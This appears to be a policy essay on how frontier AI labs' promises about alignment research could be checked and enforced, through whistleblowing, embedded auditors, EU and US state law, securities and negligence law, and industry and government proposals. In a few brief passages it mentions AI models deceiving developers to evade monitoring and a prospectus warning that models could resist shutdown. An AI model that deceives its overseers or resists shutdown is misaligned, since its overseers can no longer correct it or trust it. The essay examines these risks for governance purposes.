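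Employees are a useful check on both the lab and its evaluators, because they know what the company left out. Anthropic's policy requires the company to share its unredacted Risk Reports with many of its staff, any of whom could notice if the public version gave a false impression. They still need a safe way to report it. A lab can easily discourage such reports, as OpenAI's former exit agreements did by putting departing employees' equity at risk if they criticised the company.

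Only two of the nine companies in the Index, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published a whistleblowing policy. The experts liked some parts of the policies they saw, such as anonymous channels and explicit coverage of violations of safety frameworks. The policies were much weaker on what happens after someone files a report, and even the leading companies scored at or near zero on standards for investigating one. Meta's policy was reasonable on paper, but the experts marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

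Labs should let staff take concerns about a safety promise directly to the outside auditor, because an internal hotline isn't enough if the complaint is about the people who run it. Staff should also be able to show the auditor confidential records without breaching their contracts. The auditor should report how many complaints it received and how many it upheld, without identifying anyone. Labs can change their own contracts now, though Congress may eventually require stronger protection.

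### The least access for each promise

Labs have good reasons to limit access, so outsiders should ask for as much as a promise needs and no more.

| Promise | Least access needed | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a research agenda | Public documents | Compares it with the promised date and contents |
| Support outside researchers | Contact with the recipients | Asks what money or access they got, and when |
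| Publish all safety findings | The register of studies and the computing logs | Looks for studies that are late or missing |
| Employ a number of safety researchers | Staff records and confidential interviews | Checks how people spend their time |
| Give safety research a share of compute | Job records, and suppliers' records of the total | Samples the jobs that the lab counts as safety |
| Reduce a known fault | The finished model, before release | Runs tests that the lab hasn't seen |
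| Hold back training until a safety result | Continuing access to training records and test results | Confirms the result before the run starts |

An auditor could do most of these checks at the end of a quarter, in a few weeks and without being based at the lab. But if a lab has promised not to start training a model until it has a particular result, an auditor who arrives three months later may find that the model already exists. The lab therefore needs to have an evaluator in place before it decides whether to train, with the right to tell the public if training starts without that result.

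## Who sets the expectations and what happens when they are missed

An evaluator inside a lab can tell the public that the lab has broken a promise, but can't make the lab keep it. Only someone with power over the lab's money, models or legal position can do that.

### Who can act

Several groups could set expectations for safety research, and their powers differ a great deal.

| Who sets the standard | What they can do when a lab misses it | Main weakness |
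|---|---|---|
| The lab itself | Delay a model, replace a manager or rewrite the policy | It judges its own conduct |
| Labs acting together | Criticise a member or expel it | They all gain from a low standard |
| Auditors | Report the failure or refuse to certify the lab | They can't fine the lab or stop it |
| Legislators and regulators | Fine the lab, or block a model if the law allows it | They are slow and short of expertise |
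| Courts | Award damages, or occasionally order a lab to stop | They usually act after the harm |
| Investors | Sell their shares, replace directors or sue | Most of them want growth |

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies the scholar Mark Bovens's accountability test. The test requires that outsiders can see what an organisation did, that a competent body can demand an explanation, and that the same body can impose consequences. Rost finds that the labs' voluntary commitments meet none of these conditions. One of his examples is the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2024, when "no accountability mechanism was triggered".

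His ratings are one analyst's judgement, and he wants others to repeat them. He also overstates the case slightly, since five senators did ask OpenAI to explain itself. But they couldn't make the company give a figure, and nobody could penalise it for falling short. Several laws have come into force since then, so the same events might have consequences today.

### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring developers to devote resources to safety. Its AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or by another method.

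Measure 8.2 of the Code requires a company's management to oversee the allocation of "appropriate" resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. The measure lists staff, money, access to information and compute, but it sets no amount or share of compute. The resources are for people who assess, reduce and oversee the risks of the company's models, which may not include a team studying how to supervise future systems. On research itself, a recital in the introduction says only that the Code "should encourage" companies to advance the state of the art in safety.

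The EU's AI Office could still argue that the word "appropriate" covers some research. The Code defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, so if a lab's safety argument depends on a monitor that no longer works well, the Office could argue that the research needed to replace it is necessary too. Nobody has tested this reading.

The Code is stronger on missed promises. At least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident that casts doubt on its safeguards, a company must review whether it has followed its own safety framework. The review must list and explain each failure, and include a plan to correct the problem if more failures are likely. When the company changes the framework, it must record how and why, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. If a lab made a compute promise in its framework and missed it, it would have to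 tell the regulator, though not necessarily the public.

The Commission has been able to request information, examine models and recall them since 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 101 of the AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit would be €1.5 billion. The fines are for breaking the Act, so a company that departs from the Code can still argue that it complied with the Act in some other way.

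California relies on disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies most of its duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework describing their approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security and the internal use of models. Alignment research is not one of the ten, and developers don't have to disclose their safety staff or compute.

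SB 53 makes it harder to change a promise quietly. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. The penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026), sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. An earlier version would have required audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to another Assembly analysis.

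New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the California model. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, her office said developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident and would face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits. An auditor who checks a lab against its own framework can enforce a promise about research only if the framework includes that promise.

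| Law | Safety research | Resources for safety | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Encouraged | "Appropriate" for managing risk, including compute | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | Not required | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not required | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million |

Even the duties to disclose have gaps. In California, a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Lawyers could disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face. The EU Code is clearer, because it requires a first report within five days when a model is involved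 in a serious cybersecurity breach.

### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

The most direct way to enforce an expectation is to put it in a framework that the law obliges the lab to follow. If OpenAI's California framework promised 5 million chip-hours a quarter for alignment research and OpenAI delivered 3 million, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty. A promise of "substantial investment" would leave little to enforce. Stelling and colleagues point out that the law is unclear about what counts as a lab violating its own framework, so even a precise promise might lead to a long argument.

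SB 53 also partly covers promises made outside the framework. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A blog post claiming that a lab spends 20% of its compute on preventing loss of control could count as such a statement. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a lab that meant to provide the compute and later changed its mind would probably not be in violation.

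Consumer-protection law works similarly. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. That clearly covers a lab that advertises its chatbot as independently tested when nobody has tested it. The standard is harder to apply to a promise about superalignment, because few people choose a chatbot based on the lab's research budget. Under its general powers, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It obtains an order, and can seek penalties if the company violates it.

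Securities law became more important when Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. A company that sells securities must not misstate a material fact or leave out a fact that investors need to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Investors who sue for fraud normally have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result. They don't have to prove intent if the false statement was in the prospectus of a public offering.

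Suppose Anthropic reported in an annual filing that 10% of its research compute went to safety, when the true figure was 4%. If its shares fell when the truth came out, investors might have grounds to sue. If it had written only that it "invests heavily in safety", a court could dismiss the phrase as too vague to rely on. The risk of a lawsuit makes a number in a financial filing more trustworthy than one in a blog post, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep numbers out of the filing.

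Anthropic's draft prospectus warned, among other things, that its models could "resist shutdown", according to a Reuters report that Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites. The company had also reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade, about 80% of it under contracts it can't cancel. Those figures cover all computing, so investors can't tell from them how much will go to safety research. The opinion piece argues that the contracts give Anthropic a powerful incentive not to pause, which is plausible because it would owe roughly $414 billion whether or not it was training a model.

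The warnings mainly protect the company. An investor who has read that Claude might resist shutdown can hardly complain later that Anthropic hid the danger. Securities law can punish a lab for lying about a small safety budget, but it doesn't require the lab to spend more.

Shareholders have one other option. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. In Delaware, where it is incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance. If a company is listed, they must hold 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Many investment funds could meet that condition, but judges give directors wide discretion over the balance.

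### Reasonable care

If a model injures somebody, a court may have to decide whether the lab took reasonable care. In a negligence case, the injured person generally has to show that the lab owed them a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that the failure caused the harm.

The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known way of thinking about the second step in 1947. A company should take a precaution if

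B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a monitor costs $20 million a year and would cut the yearly chance of a $5 billion accident from 2% to 1%. It prevents an expected loss of $50 million, so a lab that left it out would have trouble defending itself. Courts rarely have numbers this neat and treat the formula as a guide.

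Labs might well argue that nobody else in the industry does any better. Hand had earlier rejected that defence in the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, in which two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm. With working radios, the crews would have heard the forecast and could have stayed in harbour. The owner argued that most tugs carried no such radios. Hand held the owner responsible anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Industry practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but the court decides. A lab therefore can't prove that it acted reasonably just by showing that its rivals also spend 6% of their research compute on safety.

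Published codes help a court decide whether a developer took reasonable care. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter of the EU Code as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations elsewhere. An injured American could cite the chapter as evidence of what a careful developer does, although it has no legal force in the United States.

Negligence law is much better at making labs adopt known safeguards than at making them do research. If a lab left a working monitor off, a claimant can explain how it would have stopped the accident. But a claimant who blames the lab for refusing to fund five years of work on scalable oversight would have to prove that the work would have succeeded in time, which even the researchers couldn't have known. Damages also can't make up for a catastrophe that kills the people who would have claimed them or does more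 harm than the lab could pay for with everything it owns.

thezvi quotes Dario Amodei's view that liability alone isn't enough, but that AI laws shouldn't weaken it either. Amodei wants labs to remain responsible for harm that they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation. thezvi agrees with him on both points. This matters for research, because a law that treated compliance as a complete defence would remove one of the few reasons to do more than it requires.

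### What Anthropic, OpenAI and the White House have proposed

Anthropic's proposals became more demanding during 2026. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing of risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. In November he extended the government's role to training and internal use. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his five principles, which would apply only to companies at the frontier:

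- Labs would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier lab would admit embedded evaluators, in a system modelled on bank supervision.
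- A lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could stop labs from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

The last two bear most directly on alignment research. During the wait, the lab could still use the new model for safety work, so safety researchers would have up to three months with it before capability researchers could use it. That would largely solve the problem of late access. The capability thresholds would reward labs for results, since a lab that neglected alignment research might be unable to train its next model. But Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds, and most of the difficulty is in deciding how much safety is enough.

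OpenAI published its own blueprint on 2 June. It would replace the state laws with a federal law based on their shared elements, and require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate frontier models before release. It also includes yearly outside audits and a programme to make society more resilient to attacks. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, goes through the blueprint provision by provision.

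Her main criticism is that the old rules would be gone for some years before the new ones worked. Congress could cancel the state laws in a day, but CAISI has no agreed way to measure loss of control or self-improving AI, and there is no body of certified auditors. OpenAI also leaves "severe risk" undefined, although its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term.

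CAISI's evaluation would be mandatory, but the centre couldn't block a release, and if the centre missed a deadline, the lab could go ahead. The outside audits would check whether a lab had followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were fair. Khan suggests filing an unredacted copy with a regulator. She adds that with only about five frontier labs, the government might do the assessments itself faster than a new private industry could. These are strong objections, though OpenAI deserves some credit for saying, if only in one sentence, that labs should face liability for severe harm with no blanket exemption.

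The White House took a lighter approach. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Amodei welcomed it as support for steps like embedded evaluators.

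| | Can the government stop a model? | Does safety progress decide whether training continues? | What happens to state laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | Yes, including in training | Yes, above thresholds still to be set | They remain, and may go further |
| OpenAI's blueprint | No | No | Federal law replaces those on the same risks |
| White House Accord | No | No | No effect |

### Objections to binding rules

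Critics suspect that the leading labs want regulation to protect them from competitors. In remarks relayed by Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulation for companies with "armies of lawyers" lets incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could switch it off.

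The usual reply is that small companies would be exempt, as they largely are in California. A start-up there that has trained a frontier model but earns less than $500 million only has to publish a basic report on it. Khan thinks this answer is incomplete, because a start-up would have to pay for audits and evaluations just as it tried to reach the frontier. Whether that expense keeps rivals out depends on where the threshold is and who pays. A common fund, with larger contributions from larger labs, would reduce the problem. So would letting the regulator develop its own tests, instead of developing them with the labs it will evaluate, as CAISI would under OpenAI's blueprint.

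Rules can also go out of date. In his June policy essay, Amodei described political institutions as very slow. Khan gives the example of a law on reporting cyber incidents that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, there is still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

Legislators can put the duties in the law and leave an agency to set the thresholds. But an agency that can easily change its rules is easier for the best-informed company to influence. Khan therefore wants the agency to consult the public and give reasons for each change, as US agencies normally must. This takes months, and a lab may train another model in that time. A sensible compromise would let the agency tighten a threshold temporarily at once, but require the full process before it makes the change permanent or loosens anything.

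A lab may also write one document for the regulator and follow another. thezvi says Anthropic has done this, with a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. Anthropic has a reasonable motive, because breaking a promise in the legal document can lead to a penalty, and a company that had to put every ambition there might publish fewer of them. But the state can then most easily enforce the less ambitious document. Legislators could narrow the gap by requiring the legal framework to repeat every dated or numerical safety promise the lab has made in public. The lab could still describe its hopes elsewhere if it labelled them as hopes.

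Competition with China is another argument against a slowdown. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected one because "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". If each 90-day wait delayed an American lab's next model by the full 90 days, two generations of models would use up a six-month lead. The real loss would probably be smaller, since people and older models could continue the research during the wait.

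Amodei would answer this by combining the rules with tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of data centres. thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Both men assume the controls will work, and stronger controls may make China less willing to agree to limits of its own. The objection therefore has some force against long compulsory delays, but almost none against making labs disclose how much safety research they do, because disclosure wouldn't delay their models.

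Other critics consider Amodei's plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*. This may improve the chances of stricter rules, although Trump could still veto them.

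### Would anything happen if OpenAI closed the team today?

Suppose that OpenAI made its 2023 promise now, gave the team much less compute than 20%, and closed it after ten months.

| Rule | Would closing the team trigger it? | What would trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | A broken promise in the published framework, or a misleading statement about managing catastrophic risk |
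| EU Code | Probably not | Too few resources for people with assigned duties to manage systemic risk |
| Consumer-protection law | No | A deceptive claim that affected customers' choices |
| Securities law | No | A false or misleading statement that cost investors money |
| Negligence | No | An injury that reasonable care would have prevented |
| White House Accord | No | Nothing with legal force |

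Current law doesn't stop a lab from closing an alignment team, but the consequences for OpenAI would depend on where it had written the promise. A promise in a blog post, like the one in 2023, would be hard to enforce. If the promise were in the California framework, OpenAI would have to give the state a public justification within 30 days of dropping it, and might owe a penalty for each period in which it had failed to deliver.

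The refused requests for chips would be easier to bring to light. SB 53 protects employees who report their company to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe it has broken the Act. A contract that threatened their equity for making such a report would be illegal. But if the framework contained no promise, an employee who knew only that managers had turned down the team's requests would have no violation to report. They would have to show that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger.

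The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team in August 2026 is a closer case, because that team assessed catastrophic risks. The EU Code requires clear responsibility for that work and appropriate resources for the people who do it. The AI Office could ask OpenAI who now holds each responsibility and how much staff and compute they have. No regulator had the power to demand this information in 2024.

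Even when a rule applies, the penalty may be too small to deter a lab. Anthropic's compute cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If a lab with that bill withheld 1% of its compute from safety research, it would free about $56 million worth of compute every quarter, while California's maximum fine would cover less than half an hour of its total computing. A better penalty would grow with the shortfall, like the extra compute that OpenAI would owe under the rewritten version of its pledge. If the lab no longer had a team able to use that compute, the law could direct it to outside researchers.
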